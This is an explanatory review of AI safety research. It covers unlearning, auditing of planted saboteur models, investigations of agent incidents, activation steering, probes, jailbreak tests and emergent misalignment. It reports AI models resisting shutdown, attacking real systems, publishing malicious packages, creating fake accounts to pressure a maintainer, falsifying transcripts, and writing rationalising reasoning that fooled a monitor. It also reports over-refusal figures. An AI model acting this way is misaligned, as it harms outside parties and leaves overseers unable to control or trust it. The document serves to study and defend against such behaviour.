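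The activations helped to explain how the knowledge was hidden. With some unlearning methods, text about cybersecurity seemed to trigger a disruption of the model's later computation. Others let the answer form in the middle layers, then suppressed it near the output by strengthening neurons that are active on all text. These neurons became 3 to 50 times as strong, or hundreds of times as strong with one method. Two further methods, K-FADE and CUT, pushed the activations for cybersecurity questions in a common direction. When the researchers removed that direction, the share of correct answers ranked first rose from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. In several models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons brought back some of the suppressed answers.

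Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without looking inside the models. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then asked about other removed facts that the models couldn't infer from these. Accuracy on the other facts returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. Hiding knowledge may be enough to stop ordinary users of a company's service from getting it, but it gives much less protection when a developer releases the weights, because anyone who has them can undo the change.

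### Why planted faults may be easier to find

Almost all of these results come from faults that researchers planted deliberately, usually by briefly training the model on a narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that such training biases a model's activations even on unrelated text. Subtracting the original model's activations from the altered model's on just the first few tokens of random text can reveal the subject of the training. These methods worked less well when the researchers mixed unrelated material into the training, and faults that arise naturally may leave no such trace.

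Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the method of planting a trait matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they trained seven versions in different ways and adjusted the training so that all seven showed the quirk about equally often. If one version was easier to read than another, this was unlikely to be because it showed the quirk more often.

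The most realistic method built the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's original training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This usually produced some of the models that were hardest to interpret. Another method was *distillation*, in which a fresh model learns only from the outputs of one that already has the quirk. An investigator using activation oracles found the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained models and 16.3 per cent in distilled ones. The rate was 5.6 per cent for models distilled from one that had learned from pairs of answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data is written in an unnatural style, which leaves detectable traces in a model trained on it but not in its distilled copies.

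Adding unrelated data to make model organisms more realistic sometimes made the quirk harder to find and sometimes easier. The ranking of training methods also changed between quirks and between the two kinds of model. AuditBench found large differences between training methods too, though it didn't control for how strongly its models showed their quirks. A tool's success rate on one kind of model organism is therefore a poor estimate of its success rate on another, and a worse one for faults that nobody planted. These experiments used models with about a billion weights and quirks that weren't dangerous, so the size of the drop may differ in a large model.

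The best results in *The Model Organism Lottery* generally required a copy of the model without the quirk. An auditor of a new commercial model can compare it with earlier versions, but those may share a fault that developed gradually, and the comparison will show thousands of intended changes alongside any unwanted one.

Anthropic has tested its real pre-release procedure in a similar way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined five models, three of which Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company. The audit identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless models. But with only three saboteurs in the test, a procedure that catches 37 per cent of saboteurs would still have a one in twenty chance of catching them all. The researchers had also not trained these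 models to conceal what they were doing, so the test gives little evidence about whether the procedure would catch a model that hides its aims.

Natural faults can be easier to find in some ways, because researchers train many model organisms to deny their behaviour, whereas an accidental fault may be in plain view. The Russian replies came from ordinary training, and the researchers who confirmed the cause knew something was wrong before they looked at any activations.

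## Investigating why a model misbehaved

After an incident, investigators have to find out why the model misbehaved. Rajamanoharan, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. The model may have been trying to escape oversight. It may have misread a request to remove unused files. Or it may have learned in training to remove whatever gets in the way of finishing a task.

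Each cause calls for a different response. If the model wanted to escape oversight, the company should stop using it and distrust its earlier work and its good test results. If the model misread a request, clearer instructions may be enough. If it has a bad habit, the company has to find the training tasks that rewarded the habit, because a new instruction covers only the situations its writer thought of. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

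### The steps of an investigation

Published investigations differ in their details, but a thorough one would go through six steps:

1. Collect the transcripts, including the model's reasoning and actions, and check that nobody has altered them.
2. List the rival explanations and what each one predicts. If the model misread its instructions, for example, clearer ones should stop the behaviour.
3. Change one thing about the situation and run the model again many times. In *resampling*, investigators cut the transcript off just before the harmful act, edit it, and let the model continue.
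4. Read the activations at the same points, looking for information that the text omits.
5. Strengthen or suppress the suspected representation and see whether the behaviour changes.
6. Keep the explanations whose predictions came true, and test them on new situations.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls this work the "science of misalignment" and argues that it doesn't require near-complete understanding of a model. Investigators already know what the model did and in what circumstances, so they only have to work out which of a few explanations is right. Proving the model safe in general, by contrast, would mean ruling out harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen yet.

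### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism when a shutdown would interrupt their work. Some people took this as a sign of a survival drive. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested that explanation in a similar setup.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command repeatedly to get maths problems, then submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that running the command again would shut the machine down. A shutdown would prevent the model from submitting its answers. The researchers counted the model as allowing the shutdown only if it ran the command immediately, so even looking around first counted as a failure. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

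| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It may get a shutdown notice and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

Whenever the model failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of these failures, it also wrote that the notice might be part of the challenge. From this reasoning, the researchers inferred that the model couldn't determine which instruction took priority, and the clearer wording confirmed this. The same wording worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

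The prompts and the model's written reasoning were therefore enough to answer the main question. A strong survival drive should have appeared when the model learned that it would be wiped, and it didn't. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the model could still have a mild preference for survival. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, and the model may not have believed the threat, since its reasoning often treated the situation as artificial. Google DeepMind also doesn't claim that its prompt wording would work in other settings.

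Palisade's clarified prompts had reduced resistance to shutdown but not eliminated it. Google DeepMind also found that, in its setup, these prompts worked less well than its own wording. In more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, also found that compliance depends on how clear the instruction is. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

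One reader of the DeepMind study objected to the diagnosis of "ambiguity", arguing that the model had worked out that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, and that the clear instruction merely outweighed this reasoning. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful act it might lead to. One of the researchers replied that trying to finish a particular task is not evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The researcher is right about self-preservation, but a model can still do a lot of damage just by trying to finish a task.

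### Claude models on the open internet

In 2026, several Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside company. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July after reviewing about 141,000 test runs. It described them as closer to operational failures, because the models apparently mistook the real internet for part of a simulation.

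On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outside system and tried eight times, before and after the attack, to abandon an impossible task.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly called the internet a simulation. It might have been honestly mistaken, it might have known the internet was real and written otherwise,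 or it might have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

To find out whether the model could recognise the evidence, the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified signs of the real internet in only 1 per cent of cases. The comparison exaggerates the bias, because the investigators asked the copies a direct question and didn't show them the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access.

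The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged this in up to 88 per cent of answers soon after it committed to the plan, but almost never by the time it published the package. It acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its operators wouldn't read its answers (27 per cent of answers, compared with 13 per cent otherwise).

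Resampling provided the best evidence that the model had not made an honest mistake. Just before the model committed to the plan, the investigators added signs that the internet was real. The share of responses saying that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still went ahead about 45 per cent of the time, as often as before. Only a plain statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of runs.

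Another experiment suggested that the model continued partly because it had already started. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing in its context, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased and that the model pursued its task recklessly. The company found no sign of any goal beyond the task. The biased reasoning also misled one of the company's text monitors, which flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when shown the reasoning and about 50 per cent without it.

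### What the activations added

The investigators then searched Mythos 5's activations for doubts that were missing from its written reasoning. They used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, and the *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Where the reasoning described the environment as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly on the template lens at 11.6 per cent of tokens, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar control text. The autoencoders' descriptions indicated that something was real at 44 of the 234 actions for which the reasoning mentioned a simulation.

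Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, but weak evidence that the model was less certain than its writing suggested. The autoencoder result is especially hard to interpret because "real" has several meanings. For example, one explanation referred to a real payment page having loaded, where "real" could mean that the page belonged to a real company or just that it wasn't an error message.

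In 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, explanations of the model's activations repeatedly described it as rationalising, for instance as "building a justification for continuing". These descriptions could reveal a motive, but they may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated. The activations therefore added a reason to doubt the model's sincerity but did not show that it was insincere. Most of the evidence against an honest mistake came from resampling and follow-up questions.

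Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This preference reasonably reflects how hard the other methods are to use, but written reasoning had misled the company in July.

In its assessment of Mythos 5 before these incidents came to light, Anthropic reported, based on the model's activations, that it was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. The incident investigation, however, found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of awareness in different situations. For the same reason, investigators can't explain one act just by citing findings from earlier tests of the model.

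### Similar attacks with different causes

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real in 89 per cent of its answers, but it also usually stated that it had permission. When the investigators added further evidence that the company was real, the model engaged with the site in 67 per cent of runs, compared with 69 per cent before. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was just reading pages or data. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

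An unreleased research model broke into an outside system after its target machine shut down on schedule. While looking for the target, it had tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because when the investigators reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5 per cent of the time. When it was told beforehand that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

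These differences point to different remedies. Opus 4.7 needed a clear statement of what it had permission to attack, and the research model needed a way to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to address both needs by stating which systems are within the task and checking that the task is solvable. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.

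Neither remedy would be enough for Mythos 5, so Anthropic also searched the model's training for the origin of its biased reasoning. In about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, the model had excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on, so there was no simple sign that training rewarded it. Anthropic didn't find a single root cause.

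Before finishing Mythos 5, Anthropic had removed some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because they seemed to make it lazy. Researchers later retrained a version from midway through training with a wider set of such exercises. Its average bias score was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake. This is a good example of an investigation changing how a company trains its models, though the evidence came from behaviour and not from activations.

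### The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute

AISI had a separate incident in July 2026, when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 with Mythos 5. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so this incident was not caused by the configuration error behind the earlier ones.

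XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that separate investigations by AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but that the two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested.

Behaviour in simulated tests can't easily settle this. When Anthropic recreated the main features of these incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake. Recognising a simulation seems to have made them less careful, so it could make them look worse in this test even if it makes them look better in others.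 Researchers could suppress the models' representations of being in a test. If the newer models still behaved better than Mythos 5, that would support the training explanation.

### Evidence from the attack on Hugging Face

Investigators had much more text to work with after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on the agents' transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files they had sent one another. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

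The text was enough to correct an early account of the motive. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI initially reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR found that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had done so. Their reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway.

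Neither of METR's main sources contained activations. Henry searched METR's and OpenAI's reports and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either. He also quotes METR as saying that it couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI had said its own researchers couldn't either. Without the model, investigators can't resample its decisions or compute its activations. In its technical report, OpenAI says it plans to improve oversight by monitoring written reasoning more.

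Reading activations would probably have added less here than in the Mythos 5 case, because the agents were so open about what they were doing. However, they had falsified small parts of some transcripts. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

Activations wouldn't automatically solve the problem of altered records. Investigators usually compute them afterwards by running the model on the saved text, so if an agent has changed that text, the activations will reflect the changes. A developer could save activations while the model runs, but Henry points out that keeping them all isn't feasible and suggests recording only the output of probes for particular concepts.

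### From an activation to a motive

A representation of deception could be active because a model plans to deceive someone, suspects that someone is deceiving it, or has just decided to be honest. Its activity shows what the model is processing, but doesn't establish a motive, which would explain why the model acts and help predict what it would do if the situation changed. Investigators who already suspect a motive can easily find an activation that seems to confirm it.

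How much a reading should change investigators' minds depends on how often it would appear anyway. Suppose they think it equally likely that a model knew it was causing real harm and that it didn't. If a suspicious reading appears in 30 per cent of models that know and 20 per cent of models that don't, it raises the probability that the model knew from 50 to only 60 per cent. A second suspicious reading, from an equally accurate tool, would raise it to 69 per cent if the tools' errors were independent. If the same feature of the text misled both tools, the probability would stay at 60 per cent.

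A comparison group helps show how often a reading appears when the suspected motive is absent. The unreleased research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it wouldn't attack a real target, but it continued with its task in 210 of these. In 10 of the 210, the autoencoders' descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation. Anthropic then checked answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, and found no reliable sign of rationalisation. This makes the finding more credible, but rationalisation appeared in only about 5 per cent of the 210 answers. At that rate, a comparison group would need about 60 answers before finding no cases became surprising.

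Steering the model's activations would be a stronger test. In the September assessment, Anthropic edited the transcripts but did not steer the activations. If Mythos 5 had unwritten doubts about whether it was in a simulation, strengthening their representation might make it stop, while adding random vectors of the same length should not. If it carried on, the doubts might be present without influencing its choice, which would fit its behaviour when investigators added written evidence that the internet was real.

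Changing the situation can also distinguish motives that look the same in the activations. A model that attacks to finish a task should stop when it can finish in another way or give up without a penalty, while a model that seeks access to outside systems for its own purposes should keep trying.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that only behavioural evidence will convince people who must take expensive action. Redwood still thinks internals are useful for detecting misalignment, developing remedies and persuading the smaller group who accept that kind of evidence. Activations can also help investigators find behavioural evidence. If the activations show a sign of doubt at one point in a long transcript, investigators can use it to decide where to cut the transcript off, what to change and which question to ask the model.

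## Steering and training a model through its representations

Once investigators know why a model misbehaved, the developer has to change its behavior, and can use its representations to do so in three ways. Steering during use changes the model's activations while it runs but leaves its weights alone. Testers used this method to suppress evaluation awareness. Blocking uses a probe to score the model's reply, and if the score is too high, the software sends a refusal instead. This changes neither the activations nor the weights. Shaping representations during training changes the weights, so the model needs no intervention afterwards.

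Each method has a text-only alternative. A developer can train a model on good and bad answers instead of steering it, block replies with a text monitor instead of a probe, or improve the training data instead of intervening in the activations. In most published comparisons, the text-only method does at least as well, with fairly specific exceptions.

### Steering compared with ordinary training

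Researchers usually compare steering methods only with one another, so developers can't tell from the results whether to use any of them. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares steering with ordinary safety training, using the same examples for both. The study used three open models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B) and 5,406 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe answer.

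The ordinary method was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. It minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(safe)/p₀(safe)) − log(p(unsafe)/p₀(unsafe))])

Here p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the original model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which was 0.1 in this study, sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in p. Before training, p equals p₀ for each answer, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the bracket equals log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.63. DPO calculates this loss from the answers' probabilities, without using the model's activations.

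The three steering methods used the same pairs to learn how activations on safe answers differ from those on unsafe ones. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes the difference between the two averages and adds it while the model runs. Probe-based steering trains a linear probe to separate the two groups and adds the probe's weight vector. Flow-based steering trains a small neural network, u, that calculates which way to move a given activation to make it resemble a safe one. Slightly simplified, it applies this update three times:

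h ← h + (0.7/3) × u(h)

CAA and probe-based steering push every activation in the same direction, whereas the flow method can push different activations in different directions.

Guan and colleagues tested the models on harmful requests with two jailbreaks. AIM instructs the model to play an amoral character, and refusal suppression forbids it to use common refusal phrases. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each reply gave usable help, and its judgements matched a human reviewer's on 98.6 per cent of 624 replies. They then trained every model further on 20,000 harmless instructions and answers, without repeating the safety training or recalculating the steering vectors, and ran the tests again. The table gives averages over the three models, in per cent. Over-refusal is the share of safe requests that a model refused or largely avoided.

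| | AIM succeeded | AIM, after harmless training | Refusal suppression succeeded | Refusal suppression, after harmless training | Over-refusal | Over-refusal, after harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.1 | 73.5 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 20.5 | 16.9 |
| DPO | 2.7 | 43.6 | 1.7 | 14.9 | 27.7 | 17.5 |
| CAA | 40.7 | 73.9 | 29.1 | 39.8 | 21.7 | 16.4 |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9 | 73.5 | 28.9 | 39.1 | 20.3 | 16.4 |
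| Flow-based steering | 30.8 | 60.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 28.1 | 30.8 |

DPO was the most effective method against both attacks, before and after the harmless training. Flow-based steering helped somewhat, while the CAA and probe vectors did almost nothing. The researchers had scaled these vectors to a length of one, which may have been too weak, but longer vectors also gave poor results. On Llama, adding a CAA vector of length four at one layer raised attack success from 39 to 62 per cent, even though the vector's direction separated safe answers from unsafe ones.

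The harmless training undid much of DPO's benefit on average, but the three models differed greatly. AIM's success rate against the DPO model rose from 6.7 to 86.9 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B, but only from zero to 2.9 per cent on Llama. Steering was just as unpredictable. At Llama's sixteenth layer, the harmless training lowered AIM's success rate against flow-based steering from 15.3 to 9.9 per cent but raised that of refusal suppression from 14.4 to 25.9 per cent. At the eighth layer, AIM's success rate against flow-based steering started lower, at 7.7 per cent, but rose to 71.2 per cent after the training. A developer who lets customers train a model further therefore has to retest its safeguards afterwards, whichever method produced them.

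Most of the over-refusal came from the smallest model, which refused 48 per cent of safe requests before any intervention, 69 per cent with DPO and 63 per cent with flow-based steering. Qwen2.5-14B refused 3, 5 and 6 per cent respectively. Flow-based steering also lowered the smallest model's score on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 57.6 to 43.2 per cent, but had little effect on the other two models' scores.

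### When there are few examples

Flow-based steering did better than DPO when there was little training data. The researchers varied the number of training pairs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where refusal suppression succeeded 34.9 per cent of the time without any safeguard. With 200 carefully selected pairs, flow-based steering reduced this to 27.4 per cent, and DPO reduced it only to 33.5. With 1,000 pairs, DPO was slightly ahead. With all 5,406, DPO reached 0.3 per cent, while flow-based steering only reached 25.6. More data hardly helped CAA or probe-based steering.

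This comparison probably understates what DPO can do with few examples. The researchers kept each method's training procedure fixed, and DPO's used 256 pairs per update and two passes through the data, so 200 pairs gave it only about two updates. More passes might have closed the gap.

The quality of the training pairs mattered as well as their number. DPO did better with 5,406 selected pairs than with the full set of 63,094. After training on the full set, refusal suppression succeeded 9.9 per cent of the time. Every selected pair contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one, whereas many of the others only contrasted a better answer with a worse one.

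### Blocking replies when a probe fires

The same study compared four probes with two text monitors on 829 replies that Qwen2.5-32B had written to jailbreak prompts. The best probe, which averages the activations over the whole conversation, had an AUROC of 0.982, and the best text monitor, Qwen3Guard, had 0.996. Out of 1,000 pairs of one harmful and one safe reply, the probe would rank about 18 wrongly and Qwen3Guard about 4.

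The difference was larger in practice. At thresholds intended to flag 5 per cent of safe replies, the probe caught 98.6 per cent of harmful replies but flagged 19 per cent of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 96.8 per cent of harmful replies and flagged 5.6 per cent of safe ones. The researchers had set the thresholds using only 51 safe replies, far fewer than a developer would need, so it isn't surprising that the probe missed its target.

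A probe that looks for short runs of suspicious tokens was better at flagging harmful replies while the model was still writing them. It caught 91.3 per cent of harmful replies, typically about a seventh of the way through, and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught slightly more, and much earlier, but it wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of safe replies and needed about 760,000 times as much computation as the probe.

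To test blocking, Guan and colleagues returned to the Qwen2.5-14B model whose DPO training had worn off. The two attacks now succeeded half the time on average. When the researchers replaced every reply that the probe flagged with a refusal, attack success fell from 50.0 to 4.2 per cent. Over-refusal rose only from 10.8 to 12.4 per cent. Since

remaining attack success = original attack success × share of harmful replies missed

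the probe must have missed about 8 per cent of the harmful replies. Having the model rewrite flagged replies under a safety instruction worked equally well on this model, but less reliably on others. Responding to an alarm with stronger steering sometimes made attacks more successful.

This is the study's best result for a method that uses activations, but it doesn't show that the model's own activations were needed. The probe had been trained on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, so the researchers ran each finished reply through that model and read its activations. The probe was in effect a text monitor, and it required as much computation as one. Ordinary text monitors also worked. On the smallest DPO model, blocking with Qwen3Guard reduced AIM's success rate from 18.5 to 2.2 per cent, the same as the probe, and Qwen3Guard was better against refusal suppression. The attackers also didn't adapt their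 prompts to the safeguard, as real attackers would.

A probe on the model's own activations should use far less compute than a text monitor, and the monitoring results suggest that it would be accurate enough to be useful. So a developer who already runs a good text monitor would block with a probe mainly to save compute.

### Side effects of steering

Steering changes a model's activations on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and directions for different concepts overlap. If v is the steering vector and w is the direction of some unrelated trait, adding αv changes the score for that trait by

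change = α(w·v)

Pushing a model's activations along one trait's direction also changes its score for another trait, unless the two directions are perpendicular. If the directions w and v both have length one and w·v is 0.1, a push of strength 8 moves the other trait's score by 0.8.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured how much this matters. They used five steering methods to change refusals, hallucinations (invented facts) or social bias in three models of 2 to 8 billion weights, then tested the models on everything else, using 18 datasets in all. Their measure of side effects is the root of the average squared change on the untargeted datasets:

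side effects = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out and gives more weight to large changes. If three scores change by 2 points and a fourth by 20, the result is about 10, compared with a plain average of 6.5.

Reasoning ability hardly changed, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the other changes. Social behaviour worsened most, by up to 76 per cent on measures such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking. Steering against refusals made some models up to 26 per cent worse at judging simple moral questions. Steering against hallucinations shifted political opinions by up to 25 per cent to the right in one model and 28 per cent to the left in another.

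The refusal experiments deliberately made the models less safe by steering them away from refusal, because earlier work had found that steering towards it makes a model refuse everything. They show that refusal is entangled with other behaviours, but they don't measure the side effects of making a model safer. The hallucination experiments are closer to what a developer might want to do. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering against answers that contradict the supplied text left the model partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgement.

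That happened even with *conditional steering*, which adds the vector only when the prompt's activations resemble a chosen pattern. Conditional steering generally reduced side effects without making the steering less effective. It did badly on bias, where the condition didn't separate the relevant prompts from ordinary ones, so the vector was added too often. Discarding settings that strongly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions also reduced side effects, which often more than doubled without this filter.

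Siu and colleagues suggest that overlapping directions cause these effects, but they haven't tested this. The contrasting examples could also cause them, since examples meant to differ in one trait may also differ in another. No method was best for every model and target, so a developer would have to test each steering vector on each model.

### Circuit breakers

Training can build a change into the weights and limit it to the cases where it is needed. *Circuit breakers*, an early method of this kind, aim to make harmful text difficult for a model to continue. The training has five parts:

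1. Collect texts in which a model gives harmful help, and a second set of ordinary texts.
2. Keep an unchanged copy of the model.
3. On the harmful texts, adjust the weights so that the model's activations point in a different direction from the copy's.
4. On the ordinary texts, adjust the weights so that the activations stay close to the copy's.
5. Concentrate on the harmful texts at first, then gradually shift the emphasis to the ordinary ones.

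The two losses are

harmful texts: max(0, cos(h, h₀))

ordinary texts: ‖h − h₀‖

where h is the new activation and h₀ is the copy's. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the first loss falls to zero once the new activations no longer resemble those that produced the harmful text. The method doesn't depend on recognising the attack, because it acts on what the model has started to write.

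*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that the training changed the model's activations as intended. When the researchers made Llama 3 8B begin a reply with the first words of a drug recipe, its activations diverged from the original model's and often became much larger. However, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to an attack that the original paper had tested, and the attack then succeeded every time. The attack requires access to the weights because it alters the vectors that represent the input instead of the words, but its success shows that the model still had the harmful ability.

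Safe behaviour can also survive training that seems to remove it. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) examined models that had become less safe when developers trained them to reason at length. Two of these models gave harmful answers to 33 and 45 per cent of the requests in one benchmark. Removing the neurons most specific to reasoning made the models clearly safer, but removing a random 20 per cent of neurons did not. The reasoning training seems to have masked the refusals without deleting them.

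Li and colleagues used this to repair the damaged models, training them so that their activations on harmful prompts moved towards those of the copy without the reasoning neurons, while their activations on reasoning tasks stayed the same. This made four reasoning models significantly safer without reducing their performance. The same approach might restore safeguards lost during harmless fine-tuning, as happened with Guan and colleagues' DPO models, but it would have to be compared with simply repeating the DPO.

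### Concept ablation during fine-tuning

A model may learn more from its training data than the developer intended. Researchers have trained models on computer code with hidden security holes and found that the models then gave harmful advice, such as suggesting self-harm, when asked about everyday subjects. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general. The training data are consistent with two lessons, "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and the model partly learns the second.

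*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) tries to keep a model from learning an unwanted lesson from its training data. The researchers find a direction that represents the unwanted concept and remove it from the activations each time the model processes a training example. They update the weights as usual, but the model has to fit the examples without using the concept. After training, they stop removing the direction.

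*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested whether CAFT could prevent a related problem, the shift that narrow training causes in a model's activations even on unrelated text. The researchers removed the direction of the shift at the middle layer during training. The shift became modestly smaller, but much of it remained in every model. This suggests that training can still produce much the same effect in other ways when only one direction at one layer is removed, though the test didn't measure how well CAFT prevents emergent misalignment.

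CAFT also requires someone to identify the unwanted concept, and removing a concept entirely may remove something useful. A later method, in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), finds the direction without labels, using the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. It then keeps the model from learning the false association but leaves the concept available.

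### Preventative steering with persona vectors

*Preventative steering* does the opposite of CAFT and adds the unwanted trait during training. It uses a *persona vector*, a direction for a character trait such as malice or flattery. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract one from a description of the trait. For malice, it has the model answer the same questions under an "evil" prompt and a "helpful" one, keeps the questions on which both prompts worked, and takes the difference between the average activations under the two prompts. The researcher then adds the vector to the activations throughout training and stops adding it when the model goes into use.

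Adding malice during training can prevent the model from acquiring it. Suppose the model would fit the bad training examples best if its activations were 3 units further along the malice direction. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce that shift. If the researcher adds the 3 units instead, fitting the examples doesn't require that weight change, and the model has no extra malice once the researcher stops adding them. If the researcher adds 5 units, training may even change the weights to subtract 2.

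Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on four sets of subtly harmful examples, then asked it general questions unrelated to them. They also tried an alternative that uses no activations and instead mixes ordinary data into the training. They calculated how improbable each answer in the ordinary data was under several deliberately misaligned models and under an aligned one. They selected the answers with the largest gap, left out refusals, and added 5 per cent of such data. The table gives the percentage of answers to the general questions that were misaligned.

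| Harmful training data | No protection | Preventative steering | Selected ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

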